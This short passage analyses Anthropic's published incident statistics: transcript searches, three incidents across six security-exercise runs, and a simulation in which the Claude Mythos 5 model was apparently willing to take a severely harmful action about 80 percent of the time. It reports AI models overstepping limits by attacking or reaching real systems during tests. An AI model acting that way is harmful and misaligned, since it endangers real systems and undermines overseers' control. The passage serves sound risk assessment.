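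Anthropic published unusually good figures for its own incidents. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as the four it had reported, but most of those runs probably gave Claude no similar opportunity to attack a real system. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from security exercises in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In a simulation of the situation behind one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. To judge how dangerous the model is, we would need to know how many of the 141,000 runs gave it a comparable opportunity.
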